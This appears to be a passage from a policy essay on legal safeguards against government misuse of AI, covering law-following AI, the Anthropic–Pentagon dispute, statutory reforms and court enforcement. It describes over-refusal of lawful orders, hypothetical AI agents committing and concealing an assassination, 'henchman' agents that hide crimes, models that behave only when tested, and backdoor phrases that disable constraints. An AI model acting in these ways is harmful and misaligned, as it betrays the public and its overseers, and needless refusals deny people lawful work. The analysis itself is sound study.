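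A treaty could reduce the fear of rivals, but the UN talks on autonomous weapons have not produced one. About 100 countries wanted binding rules when members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus. On 21 November the parties promised to develop new rules within two years, but did not settle whether they would be binding. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a critical account, treaty supporter Løvold (2026) writes that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the final hours, so the parties agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Even a binding protocol might not help protesters unless the parties gave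 it a wider scope than the convention, which does not apply to riots and other internal disturbances short of armed conflict.

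## Proposals for AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

Besides keeping people in a position to refuse unlawful orders, governments could build AI systems that also refuse them, so that an agency staffed largely by AI agents would still decline to break the law. Leading developers already train their models to refuse some unlawful orders. In 2026 one of these developers, Anthropic, went to court against the Pentagon after they disagreed over who may limit the uses of a military AI system.

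### How law-following AI would work

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) have developed the idea furthest, in *Law-Following AI*. They want AI agents in high-stakes work, especially in government, to be loyal to their users only within the law, and to refuse to break it even if nobody could ever find out. They contrast these agents with AI henchmen, which are also loyal but will break the law whenever the benefit to the user outweighs the risk. A henchman obeys the law only when that serves its user, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped.

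An AI henchman could be more useful to a criminal than a human accomplice. It has no reason to testify in exchange for a lighter sentence, and its user may be able to erase its memory. It could even hide a crime from its user, who could then truthfully deny knowing about it. O'Keefe and colleagues expect some buyers to prefer henchmen, because every legal constraint stops users from getting something they want. They therefore do not rely on the market to supply law-following agents.

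Existing law places duties only on people and organisations, so one proposal would create a new category, the "legal actor". A legal actor's actions would count in law as its own, and it would owe legal duties without needing any rights. The law already separates rights from duties in the case of small children, who have rights but few duties. The proposal would give duties to AI agents, and not to other tools, because an agent can read a law and change what it does. Its proponents argue that if a knife could detect that somebody was about to commit murder with it and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

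Slavery is an ugly precedent for imposing duties without rights, and O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge it and reject it as a model. A more practical worry is that officials could blame the machine. The proposal would not reduce the liability of developers or users, who would also have to ensure that their agents follow the law.

Many crimes require intent, and people disagree about whether software can intend anything. A court could infer an agent's intent from its instructions, its written reasoning or studies of its internal workings. For some purposes the court could skip the question, because an agent that never makes a false statement to obtain someone's property complies with the law against doing so, regardless of what it "knew".

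O'Keefe and colleagues would require the agents to obey only some laws. They give priority to the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law, which covers injuries to other people. They leave the exact list open.

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan want the law to regulate how developers design AI agents, as well as punish harm afterwards, because immunities often protect the government and its officials from lawsuits. Corporate law does both. A state charters companies only for lawful purposes and can dissolve a company that keeps breaking the law. For AI agents used by the government, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress make law-following a condition of funding. Before deploying an agent, an agency would have to prove, using a specified test, that the agent follows the law. The rule would cover agents used in surveillance, investigations, prosecutions, policing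 and prisons, but perhaps not an agent that designs leaflets for national parks.

A stricter standard of proof requires many more tests. If an agent refuses unlawful orders in 300 independent tests without a failure, the testers can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than about 1 percent of the time. Lowering that figure to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 such tests. Both figures apply only to orders like those in the tests, and an official planning a crime would try to word the order differently.

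### An order to kill and an order to spy

In one of the article's examples, set in 2032, President Palmer is losing a re-election race to Senator Stephens and would do better against Stephens's running mate. Through an AI adviser, Palmer secretly orders "Cyber SEAL Team Six", a military team of AI agents, to assassinate Stephens. The agents learn that the senator will cross the Mackinac Bridge in Michigan in a self-driving bus. They hack the bus and steer it off the bridge, killing everyone on board, and imitate the coding style of foreign hackers to hide who did it.

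If all these agents followed the law, the adviser would refuse to pass the order on, because that would help commit murder. If Palmer reached the team some other way, the team would refuse too, because the killing would be murder under military law and the law of war forbids attacks on civilians. Palmer might be immune from prosecution, but the agents' duty concerns their own actions. Palmer would then have to find people or other software to carry out the killing.

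This case is easy because the crime is explicit in the order. Palmer could instead ask one agent for the senator's travel plans and another to look for security flaws in that model of bus, and neither request is unlawful by itself. Human specialists could be fooled in the same way, but in tests, teams of AI agents have sometimes been worse than single agents at noticing harm. The scheme therefore needs at least one agent that sees the whole operation and has the authority to stop it.

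Now suppose Palmer orders the team only to read the Stephens campaign's email, and attaches a legal opinion that the senator is secretly working for a foreign government. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 normally requires an order from a special court for such surveillance. But after the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush's lawyers advised that a president could order some surveillance of Americans without one. O'Keefe and colleagues do not settle what an agent should do when the law is uncertain, but they suggest that it might consult human lawyers in hard cases and could sometimes be allowed to take some legal risk.

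### Whose reading of the law governs

| Who decides | What happens to the order to read the email | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The president's lawyers | It goes ahead once they approve it | They work for the person who gave the order |
| A court | It waits for a judge | For most orders, no judge is available in time |
| The developer | It depends on the rules the company trained in | Nobody elected the company, and the government can replace it |
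| The model | It depends on the model's own analysis | Every copy may make the same mistake |

Letting the president's lawyers decide would best fit how the executive branch works now. A February 2025 executive order makes the president's and attorney general's interpretations of law authoritative for the whole branch. If AI agents had to accept those interpretations, Palmer's legal opinion would be final.

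The president's lawyers sometimes say no. In March 2004 Acting Attorney General James Comey refused to certify Bush's surveillance programme as lawful, after Jack Goldsmith, then head of the Office of Legal Counsel, had found parts of it legally unsupported. The White House renewed the programme without Comey's signature. The legal objection had force because senior officials were willing to give up their jobs over it. Bush agreed to changes only after learning that Comey and the director of the FBI were ready to resign.

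O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan ask whether requiring the government's AI agents to follow the law would unconstitutionally interfere with the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. They think it would not, but they want a stronger argument ready because the current Supreme Court is sympathetic to broad claims of presidential power. The concern is reasonable, because if Congress could make all the government's software follow someone else's interpretation of the law, it would take over a good deal of the president's job. But Congress already requires soldiers to disobey plainly illegal orders and protects civil servants who refuse to break the law, and it has no duty to pay for AI agents at all. If the software refused an order, the president could also still ask a person to do the work, which would restore the human check that automation had removed.

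Using a court works well where Congress has already set one up. The surveillance court meets in secret, and in an emergency the attorney general can approve surveillance first and apply to the court within seven days. An agent would only have to check for a valid court order or emergency approval, which is much easier for software than deciding how much inherent power a president has. No similar court reviews an order to detain protesters before officers carry it out.

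If the model decides for itself whether an order is lawful, a clever or dishonest legal opinion might persuade every copy at once. A cautious model would also refuse many lawful orders. Suppose a government's AI agents receive a million orders a year, of which 100 are unlawful. If they refuse 95 percent of the unlawful orders and 1 percent of the lawful ones, they will make 95 correct refusals and 9,999 mistaken ones. Fewer than one refusal in a hundred would be justified, and officials would soon demand a way to override all refusals.

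It would therefore be better to limit automatic refusal to a short list of plain crimes, such as murdering a political opponent, that no legal opinion can excuse. For disputed orders that are hard to reverse, the AI system could wait until a court or a named official outside the chain of command approves them. It could carry out other doubtful orders and keep a record of them. People would still have to catch many unlawful orders, much as they do under the manifestly unlawful standard for soldiers, but agencies would be more likely to leave the system switched on.

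### What developers have built in

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new version of its constitution for Claude, the document it uses to train the model's character and values. Like Arendt and Forethought, the company warns that AI could replace the people whose cooperation illegitimate power grabs have needed. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to see itself as one of those "many hands" and to refuse to help with such power grabs, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

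Anthropic's constitution for Claude goes further than law-following AI in one respect, by asking Claude to consider whether a use of power is legitimate as well as legal. Claude is supposed to look at whether somebody gains power through a fair process, remains accountable and acts openly. Anthropic warns that existing laws may not anticipate what AI can do, and may change for the worse.

Anthropic asks Claude to do less to report wrongdoing than a conscientious official would. Claude may raise concerns or decline to continue, but for now Anthropic wants it to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission, because the company does not yet trust the model's judgment on this. The caution is understandable, since a false accusation by software could do serious damage. But if Claude refused Palmer's order, people outside the government might never hear about it.

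OpenAI has a similar document called the Model Spec. In the February 2025 version, which O'Keefe and colleagues quote, OpenAI tells models to "comply with applicable laws" and not to take illegal actions. Later that year it added broad principles against using its models for persecution, for mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic life. It presents these as applying to all its deployments, but outsiders cannot check what happens on classified networks.

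Anthropic wrote its constitution for the models it offers to the general public, and acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it. The armed forces have used one such family, Claude Gov, since March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), commercial versions of Claude have safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, while Claude Gov only records risk scores. Anthropic cannot see these scores, and the monitoring cannot affect the model's answers.

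Anthropic also had a usage policy for the military, which allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These bans were only contract terms. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it had no technical means to enforce the policy or to change or switch off a model after delivery. If an officer had used Claude Gov to compile a list of protesters, any refusal would have had to come from the model's training, and the company would not have known about it.

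In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident shows why a government would want models that refuse less often, and how a developer that removes unnecessary refusals could also remove useful ones.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal. The Pentagon insisted on a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this general policy by directing that every contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

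Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two bans. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be disastrous. He objected to surveillance mainly because, in the company's view, the law was not written for what AI makes possible. For example, the government can buy a lot of personal data without a warrant, and AI could combine it into detailed profiles of millions of people. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one.

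Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept.

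President Trump announced the next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon and some other agencies had six months to phase them out. Hegseth then declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. In a message to staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater".

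The formal designation followed on 3 March. Hegseth relied on two statutes that let the Pentagon exclude suppliers whose products could endanger its systems. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, one of his under secretaries, was still emailing Amodei about contract language, writing that they were "very close". Anthropic sued five days later in California and in the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, because the two statutes send challenges to different courts.

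The government mainly argued that a private company should not limit lawful military action. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people should decide how the armed forces fight, "not unelected tech executives". Michael said Anthropic had expected the department to call for permission if it needed an exception during an operation. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military had used Claude in one operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to it. Commanders cannot plan operations that depend on a supplier that might change its mind, and voters cannot remove its chief executive. If the law on surveillance is too weak, Congress is the proper body to strengthen it.

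This argument is strong, and Schake makes much the same one about generals. Anthropic was not refusing an unlawful order, and its bans covered some uses that might have been legal. But Schake also thinks that an officer who cannot accept a lawful order may resign, and Anthropic had offered the corporate equivalent of resigning. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, wrote in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed the Pentagon could stop using Claude and choose another supplier. The harder question was whether the government could also punish the company.

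Lin ruled against the government on 27 August 2026. She found that it had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for the company's public criticism, and that it had given Anthropic no fair chance to respond. The statute in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit that definition. Michael had warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. By the time of the ruling, the government had largely abandoned that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

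On 25 September the appeals court in Washington ruled the other way under the other statute, by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar it from defence work. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing functions "that the Department deems contractually authorized and necessary". The title of Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) indicates that the court held the designation resulted from the company's refusal of contract terms, not from its speech.

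On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The preliminary order in the California case had gone to another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, in April (TechNet, *Trade Associations Amicus Brief*, 2026).

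In principle, law-following AI is compatible with an "any lawful use" contract, because a model that refuses only unlawful orders leaves every lawful use available. But the word "deems" in Katsas's opinion may let the Pentagon decide what is authorised. It could then describe a model trained to refuse illegal orders as a security risk whenever the model and the department's lawyers disagree. A developer could reduce that danger by publishing the list of orders its model will refuse and letting the department test the model before buying it, since a refusal the customer knows about in advance is hard to call sabotage. If the ruling stands, though, developers will be safer with refusals that Congress requires than with ones they add on their own.

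The dispute also shows that one company's refusal achieves little while competitors are willing to sell. Anthropic's position resembles Richardson's in 1973, when his refusal drew enormous attention but another official still dismissed the Watergate prosecutor the same day. A law requiring the same refusal from every supplier would remove the incentive to switch.

### Unreliable machines, hidden loyalties and bad laws

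Nobody can yet guarantee that an AI system will follow the law. O'Keefe and colleagues based their case partly on the legal skills of models such as GPT-4, which recalled legal rules correctly only 59 percent of the time in one set of tests. Far more capable models have since replaced GPT-4, and the main problem now is that a system may understand a law and still break it, or obey it only when it detects that someone is testing it.

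A law-following AI agent may also have the wrong facts. An agent that plans arrests usually has only the information its users and databases provide, so an official who wants peaceful protesters detained can describe them as armed. The agent would be a poor substitute for an officer on the street, who can look at the crowd, unless it had its own access to evidence, such as live video, and instructions to check that evidence.

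Hidden loyalties are harder to detect than ordinary mistakes. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan raise the possibility of a backdoor, such as a secret phrase that switches off a model's legal constraints. A developer's employee, a foreign spy or the agency itself could insert one. Thousands of tests would miss it unless one happened to include the phrase. Researchers hope to find backdoors by examining a model's internal workings, but for now the best protection is probably to control who can change the model. An independent body could keep a copy of the version that passed the tests and regularly check that the agency is running the same one. These checks would also catch an agency that retrained the model to stop it refusing unlawful orders.

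Enemies could exploit a military system that refuses unlawful orders. They might forge a court order, or place false signs of civilians around a weapons depot to prevent an attack. Armed groups already hide among civilians because human soldiers must hold their fire, and nobody concludes that soldiers should ignore the law of war. The risk is greater with machines, since one successful trick could work on every copy until somebody fixes the flaw. This risk is a good reason to let a human commander review refusals in combat. It is a much weaker objection to refusal in the domestic uses that O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan care most about, such as policing and prosecutions.

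The most troubling objection is that a law-following agent would also follow bad laws. In 1942 the US government began removing about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, from their homes on the West Coast and detaining them in camps. The Supreme Court upheld the removal in 1944. A law-following agent told to compile lists of people to remove would have had no legal ground to refuse. A clerk could have refused on grounds of conscience, though few officials did. A ruler who controls the legislature could also legalize an abuse and then order it.

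O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan accept that the law is not a complete guide to moral behaviour and think some ethical training is probably desirable, but they don't want developers to rely on it heavily. They mention the backlash when Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi soldiers, and evidence that leading models lean left politically. Elected representatives make the law and courts interpret it, so people who disagree about morality can still accept it as a common standard. Anthropic's constitution requires more than obeying the law, and might have led Claude to refuse to compile the 1942 lists. Claude would then have put a company's idea of legitimacy above a lawful order, which is what the Pentagon objected to.

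## Proposals to rewrite statutes and strengthen courts and legislatures

An AI system trained to refuse unlawful orders helps only while the government keeps using it. Congress could also amend the laws to cover machines as well as people, and could give courts, legislators and victims ways to act when nobody in the executive branch refuses.

### Wording that covers machines

Section 275 of Title 10 keeps service members from taking part in arrests and searches, and section 7217 of the tax code forbids the White House to request an audit of a particular taxpayer. Both are weak against machines because their wording refers to people. The table shows one way to change each, with illustrative wording that does not come from any bill.

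| Statute | Present wording | Illustrative replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. 275 | "direct participation by a member" of four services in an arrest, search or similar activity | direct participation by any service that the Posse Comitatus Act covers, through its personnel or through an automated system that it owns, runs, maintains or lends |
| 26 U.S.C. 7217 | a request to "any officer or employee" of the IRS | a request to such a person, or an instruction or change to any automated system that the IRS uses |

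Under the first change, the Army could no longer lend the police a patrol system that stops people by itself, unless another law allowed it. It could still lend equipment that doesn't stop or arrest people, such as trucks and radios. Under the second, a White House aide who told an audit agent to audit a senator would commit the same crime as one who telephoned a human examiner to request the audit. An aide who tuned the agent to select the opposition's donors in general might still avoid liability, because section 7217 covers only requests about particular taxpayers.

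Amending the statutes one at a time would take years. Congress could instead pass a general clause that extends only their prohibitions to software that does the work of an "officer", "employee" or "member". Redefining those words to include software in the Dictionary Act, which defines common words for all federal law, would be a mistake, because many statutes also use them to grant power. A law that lets an officer make arrests would then let a machine make them, and software could certify Treasury payments, which only a person can do now.

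An amendment to one law can also weaken others that Congress leaves unchanged. If Congress added machines to section 275 but not to the Posse Comitatus Act, a defendant could argue that the Act therefore does not cover them. A sentence in the amendment stating that the change implies nothing about other statutes would answer that argument.

Out of habit, drafters still write laws with only people in mind. For example, a discussion draft from the U.S. Congress (2026) would bar ordering "a member of the National Guard" to enforce immigration law while on federally funded state duty, but it does not mention the Guard's drones.

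### The plan to strengthen the Posse Comitatus Act

Before the recent deployments, the most detailed plan for the Act was Nunn's *Limiting the Military's Role in Law Enforcement* (2024), published by the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University. Nunn recounts how Marines helping the Los Angeles police in 1992 fired more than 200 bullets into a house after an officer shouted "Cover me", meaning only that they should raise their weapons and be ready.

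Nunn would first have Congress narrow the exceptions to the Posse Comitatus Act, starting with the Insurrection Act, and repeal outdated ones, such as a power to use troops to protect guano islands. Congress would then extend the Posse Comitatus Act to National Guard missions that a president requests under state command, and to the District of Columbia's Guard, which always answers to the president. Nunn would also delete the Act's reference to constitutional exceptions, arguing that the Constitution contains no express ones.

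The other two changes matter more for machines. Nunn would extend the Act to the military's "direct or indirect support" for law enforcement as well as its participation, unless Congress had explicitly authorised it. Nunn would also have courts exclude evidence the government obtained by breaking the Act, and let injured people sue for damages. Under the exclusion rule, prosecutors in *Dreyer* could not have used what the naval investigator's software found if the search also broke the Act.

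The plan does not discuss autonomous systems. It mentions drones only as equipment that Defense Department guidelines let troops operate in support of the police. But its wording would still help with them, because "the military" can support an arrest by supplying a robot or updating its software, even if no soldier is nearby. However, the plan makes an exception for support that Congress has authorised, and section 272 already authorises loans of equipment, so the Army could still lend its patrol system to the police. To prevent that, Congress would also have to narrow section 272.

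A pending House bill, the *Military in Law Enforcement Accountability Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), concentrates on those loans. It would require the president to notify Congress and justify the support in writing before the military lends police equipment, trains them or operates equipment for them. The notice would have to describe how the project will be sustained, which for a patrol system should include software updates. Support could last no more than 30 days unless Congress passed a joint resolution, which would need three-fifths of the Senate. Anyone harmed by a violation could sue, and so could a state or city.

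This rule suits automation better than a ban on what members may do, because it applies to the loan and ends it automatically if Congress does nothing. But the text does not stop the Army from taking the machines back on day 30 and lending them again the next day. It also does not cover the separate programme through which police permanently acquire surplus military equipment, and it does not change section 275 or the Posse Comitatus Act. FCNL's *Support & Cosponsor the Military in Law Enforcement Accountability Act* (2026), a leaflet from a Quaker lobbying group, describes a 14-day limit and a short list of permitted emergencies, but the House text contains neither.

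None of these bills seems close to becoming law. LegiScan (2025), a site that tracks legislation, lists 32 sponsors for the House bill, all Democrats, and no action since its referral to committee. The *Stop Militarizing Our Streets Act* also went to committee when its sponsors introduced it in March 2026, according to The Lobby News. Senators introduced the *Insurrection Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) to overhaul the exception that Nunn puts first. Senator Dick Durbin drafted one amendment to apply the Posse Comitatus Act to Guard missions that a president requests and another to deny funding for activities that violate the Act. McCord (2026), in *Building Authorities for Domestic Use of the Military that Work*, proposes replacing the existing patchwork of laws with a single statute that courts could enforce.

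Some Republicans have shown interest. Shane (2025), in *House appropriators OK rebukes to recent DOD scandals in budget bill*, reports that House Republicans put language restricting military action on American soil into a defence spending bill. In 2021 and 2022, the House also passed Nunn's rule on excluding evidence, but negotiators removed it from the final defence acts both times.

A president might answer a stricter statute by claiming power directly from the Constitution. *President Trump Holds the Legal Cards on the Use of the Military*, an article in the newsletter Executive Functions, cites both the Insurrection Act and a claimed power to protect federal property and functions. Nunn answers such constitutional claims with Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in *Youngstown* (1952), the case in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills. Jackson thought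 a president's power was weakest when used against the will of Congress. The Constitution lets Congress provide for calling out the militia, so Nunn expects Congress to prevail except when a foreign enemy attacks suddenly. Mirasola (2023) also disputes the claim that presidents have inherent power to use troops against domestic unrest. These are good arguments, and an explicit statute would strengthen them, but a court would have to accept them while the troops or machines were already deployed.

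### Remedies outside the executive branch

O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter list many other possible remedies in their 2026 research agenda, nearly all as questions. They ask whether Congress should create a right to damages for government misuse of AI, change officials' immunity, or approve individual AI systems for particular functions. They also ask whether AI systems could report wrongdoing to Congress, answer its subpoenas and comply with court orders automatically. They endorse none of these measures, but they do assert that AI will strengthen the executive by default and that the legal safeguards should be ready before agencies deploy it widely.

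| Remedy | When it takes effect | Problem if the use is secret | What the executive must still do | Conflict with presidential power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damages | Usually years later | Victims may not know whom to sue | Disclose evidence and pay | Small |
| Approval by Congress | Before use | Few members may know what they are approving | Refrain from unapproved uses | Large for military operations |
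| Spending conditions | Before use | Classified budgets hide violations | Stop spending | Depends on the condition |
| Automatic reports | Within minutes | Only cleared recipients can read them | Leave the reporting switched on | Disputes over privilege |
| Automatic compliance with courts | Once a judge rules | Somebody must know enough to sue | Leave the control in place | Small for ordinary orders to stop |

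### Suing for damages

The protesters in the detention example would struggle to win compensation today. Section 1983, the main civil rights statute, covers people acting under state authority, not federal officials acting under federal law. In 1971 the Supreme Court allowed some suits against federal officers for constitutional violations, but since 1980 it has refused to extend them to new situations. Officials also have qualified immunity unless they violated a clearly established right. This favours the first officials to use a new kind of machine, because no earlier case will closely resemble theirs.

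The Federal Tort Claims Act, passed in 1946, lets people sue the government itself, but only for wrongful acts by an "employee of the Government". It generally allows claims for false arrest only if "investigative or law enforcement officers" were responsible. A robot is neither an employee nor an officer. The protesters could blame the official who deployed it, but the government would reply that the Act protects it from suits over policy choices. Congress could close this gap by treating an automated system's act as the act of an officer of the agency using it.

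Nunn's proposal would let victims sue soldiers who had acted against orders, and the Defense Department in all other cases. With an automated patrol, there may be no disobedient soldier, so the department would usually be the defendant. This helps victims because they would not have to identify anyone, but it puts less pressure on individual officials.

Damages may not put much pressure on the department either. If 400 protesters each won $10,000, the $4 million total would be 0.004 percent of a $100 billion budget. The Treasury pays most judgments against the government from a standing fund anyway. In 2002 Congress made agencies repay that fund for discrimination and whistleblower cases, and it could do the same here. Larger fixed awards for each person would deter more, especially since one faulty or abusive instruction to a machine can harm thousands of people.

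### Approval, money and reports

Requiring Congress to approve AI systems in advance can prevent harm, but Congress can't examine every system. Agencies already have hundreds of high-impact uses of AI, and their software changes constantly. It would be more realistic to require approval only for a short list of functions, such as choosing whom to arrest, stopping people in the street and selecting taxpayers for audit. Congress would ban AI from performing these functions unless a statute approved the system, and a major change to the system would need new approval.

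Congress would have to give its approval by statute. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that one house of Congress cannot block executive action by its own vote. A rule that lets a use continue until Congress objects is therefore weak, because the president can veto the objection. Forbidding the use until Congress approves it puts the burden on the president instead.

Someone must also be able to enforce the rule. Lawfare notes that the War Powers Resolution gives nobody an express right to sue, and that the general statute for challenging agency actions does not cover the president's own actions. An approval requirement should state who can sue and whom, as the House bill on military support does in part.

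Spending conditions are easier to justify constitutionally. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026) suggests that Congress fund a model to advise the president only on the condition that its prompts, outputs and logs are kept. This would be valuable because most current rules on government AI are executive orders and agency directives, which do not bind the president. But DiNapoli expects disputes over executive privilege, the president's right to keep some advice confidential. A court would also strike down a condition that transferred one of the president's exclusive powers, such as the pardon.

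Funding conditions work best when an outsider can check whether they have been met. A rule that denies money to any system without a complete log is clear. Durbin's ban on funding violations of the Posse Comitatus Act, by contrast, would mostly leave the executive's own lawyers to decide what counts as a violation.

Automatic reports could replace some of what whistleblowers do. The patrol system might notify a congressional committee whenever it starts working in a city, and report how many people it has stopped and who authorised it. The reports could omit names and tactics, or go only to members cleared to read classified information. O'Keefe and colleagues also ask whether a second AI system could audit the first without revealing sensitive information. Simple reports triggered by fixed events would be a safer first step, because software that decides what looks suspicious could accuse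 innocent people or send the committee too many false alarms.

Whoever receives the patrol system's reports needs some independence from the president. Inspectors general work inside the executive branch, and President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night in January 2025. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress, and the president cannot dismiss its head. But Congress can, and under *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. GAO could therefore receive the reports but probably could not be given the power to shut the system down.

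Contractors may have to supply the data, and the executive can pressure them too. Ahdout (2026), in *Congressional Oversight, Federal Contractors, and the Specter of an Executive Order*, warns that a recent order may lead contractors to refuse congressional requests and risk contempt. A statute requiring the reports would put contractors in a stronger position than a committee's letter does. But a report only informs Congress, which may take weeks to act or may not act at all.

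### Software that obeys a judge

A court order normally goes to an official, who tells others to comply. Software could shorten this process. A judge would sign the order electronically, and the government's system would verify the signature and stop the activity the order prohibits. This would work for an order to keep a particular detainee in the country or to preserve certain files. An order to stop treating protesters unfairly would be much harder to automate, because somebody would first have to turn it into instructions the software could follow.

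That translation can decide the result. In March 2025 a judge temporarily barred the government from handing certain migrants to foreign custody under an old wartime law, and said in court that planes carrying them should turn back. The government handed some of them over anyway and later argued that only the written order counted. A system that followed only the written order might have done the same. Judges would need to write orders for such systems precisely, perhaps with help from a technical expert who answered to the court.

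Automatically obeying court orders would also be dangerous when an order is wrong and hard to reverse. The Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Court Orders Against the Executive Branch* (2025) describes a case in which a judge gave the government until 11:59 p.m. the next day to pay certain foreign aid funds. The Chief Justice paused the order shortly before the deadline. A week later the Supreme Court left the order standing but told the judge to clarify it, taking feasibility into account. Software that paid at once would have made the appeal nearly pointless. Automation is therefore better suited to orders that stop an arrest, deportation or deletion for a few days than to orders that require an irreversible act.

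Even instant compliance with court orders would not help before a judge had ruled. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether judges need better AI tools to keep up. Such tools could help a judge read the evidence faster, but both sides would still need time to answer it. Congress could require a judge's approval before a machine takes the most serious actions, as it does for many searches.

### A design for checking each act

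Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, describe a system that could enforce such a rule, called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. They are mainly concerned that it can be hard to establish who is legally responsible when an AI agent causes harm or makes a deal, particularly when agents from several organisations interact. The design covers government and defence as well as business.

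A public registry would first link each AI agent to an identified person or organisation. Contracts and policies, written partly in code, would set out what the agent may do, and could refer to the statutes and court decisions in force at the time. A "legal interlock" would check each governed action against these rules and block any action they did not allow. A separate "control plane" would store the agent's legal status and records, and could withdraw its authority. If an agent were allowed to create copies, each copy would need its own registration, and withdrawing the original's authority would also withdraw the copies' authority.

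Suppose Homeland Security registers an agent that compiles arrest lists. Its rules might require a judge's approval for any list of more than 20 people. If an official asked for 400 names without that approval, the interlock would block the request, and the record would link the attempt to the person responsible for the agent. The design also allows rules that block an action until several named parties have each supplied part of a digital credential. One part could come from a court, much like the second key in a missile launch centre.

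The protection these parts gave would depend on who controlled them. Blycha and colleagues want the registry to be independent of the systems it governs, and do not want AI companies to own or run the legal infrastructure. They argue that whoever runs a control plane should owe duties to a court or regulator. But an organisation may run the control plane for its own agents, and the regulation of these operators is unsettled. If Homeland Security ran its own control plane, the leaders who wanted the 400 names could rewrite the rule about judges.

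The interlock also keeps a temporary copy of its rules so that it can work offline. If that copy stayed valid for 24 hours, an agency that disconnected the interlock might keep an agent running for most of a day after a court withdrew its authority. A shorter period would speed up revocation but make ordinary network failures more disruptive.

The design remains largely untested. Blycha and colleagues report that simulations comparing it with existing safeguards are running at a supercomputing centre, but give no results. They list a formal specification, an analysis of possible attacks and the governance of the registry as open questions. They acknowledge that the rules would affect an unregistered copy of a model, running on someone else's hardware, only when it tried to deal with a registered system. A statute could help by making an automated arrest order or tax demand invalid unless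 it carried a registry record. An agency could still run an unregistered model, but guards, banks and courts would have a simple reason to reject its output.

### If the marshals and the software answer to the president

When the government disobeys an injunction, a court can hold an agency or official in contempt. The president can pardon criminal contempt, which punishes past disobedience, but not civil contempt, which pressures someone to comply through daily fines or detention. In February 2026, according to Executive Functions, a Minnesota judge fined a government lawyer $500 a day until the government returned a released immigrant's identity documents.

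Judges sometimes hold federal agencies and officials in contempt but seldom fine or jail them, and appeals courts often halt the penalties that judges do impose, according to a 2018 survey cited by the Congressional Research Service. The case about the migrants led to a long contempt inquiry. In June 2026, more than a year after the transfers, Lederman's *Chief Judge Boasberg's Contempt of Court Inquiry Involving Blanche and Bove* (2026) criticised an appeals panel for, in effect, condoning the officials' conduct.

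The New Republic's *Judges Have One Defense Against Trump They (Mostly) Haven't Used Yet* explains that if a judge orders an official's detention, the US Marshals carry it out. The marshals belong to the Justice Department, but a statute requires them to execute lawful court orders. The law professor David Noll told Lawfare that enforcing legal process remains their primary duty. A president who told them to stand down would therefore be giving an unlawful order, and even the court's remedy would depend on people in the executive branch refusing to obey it.

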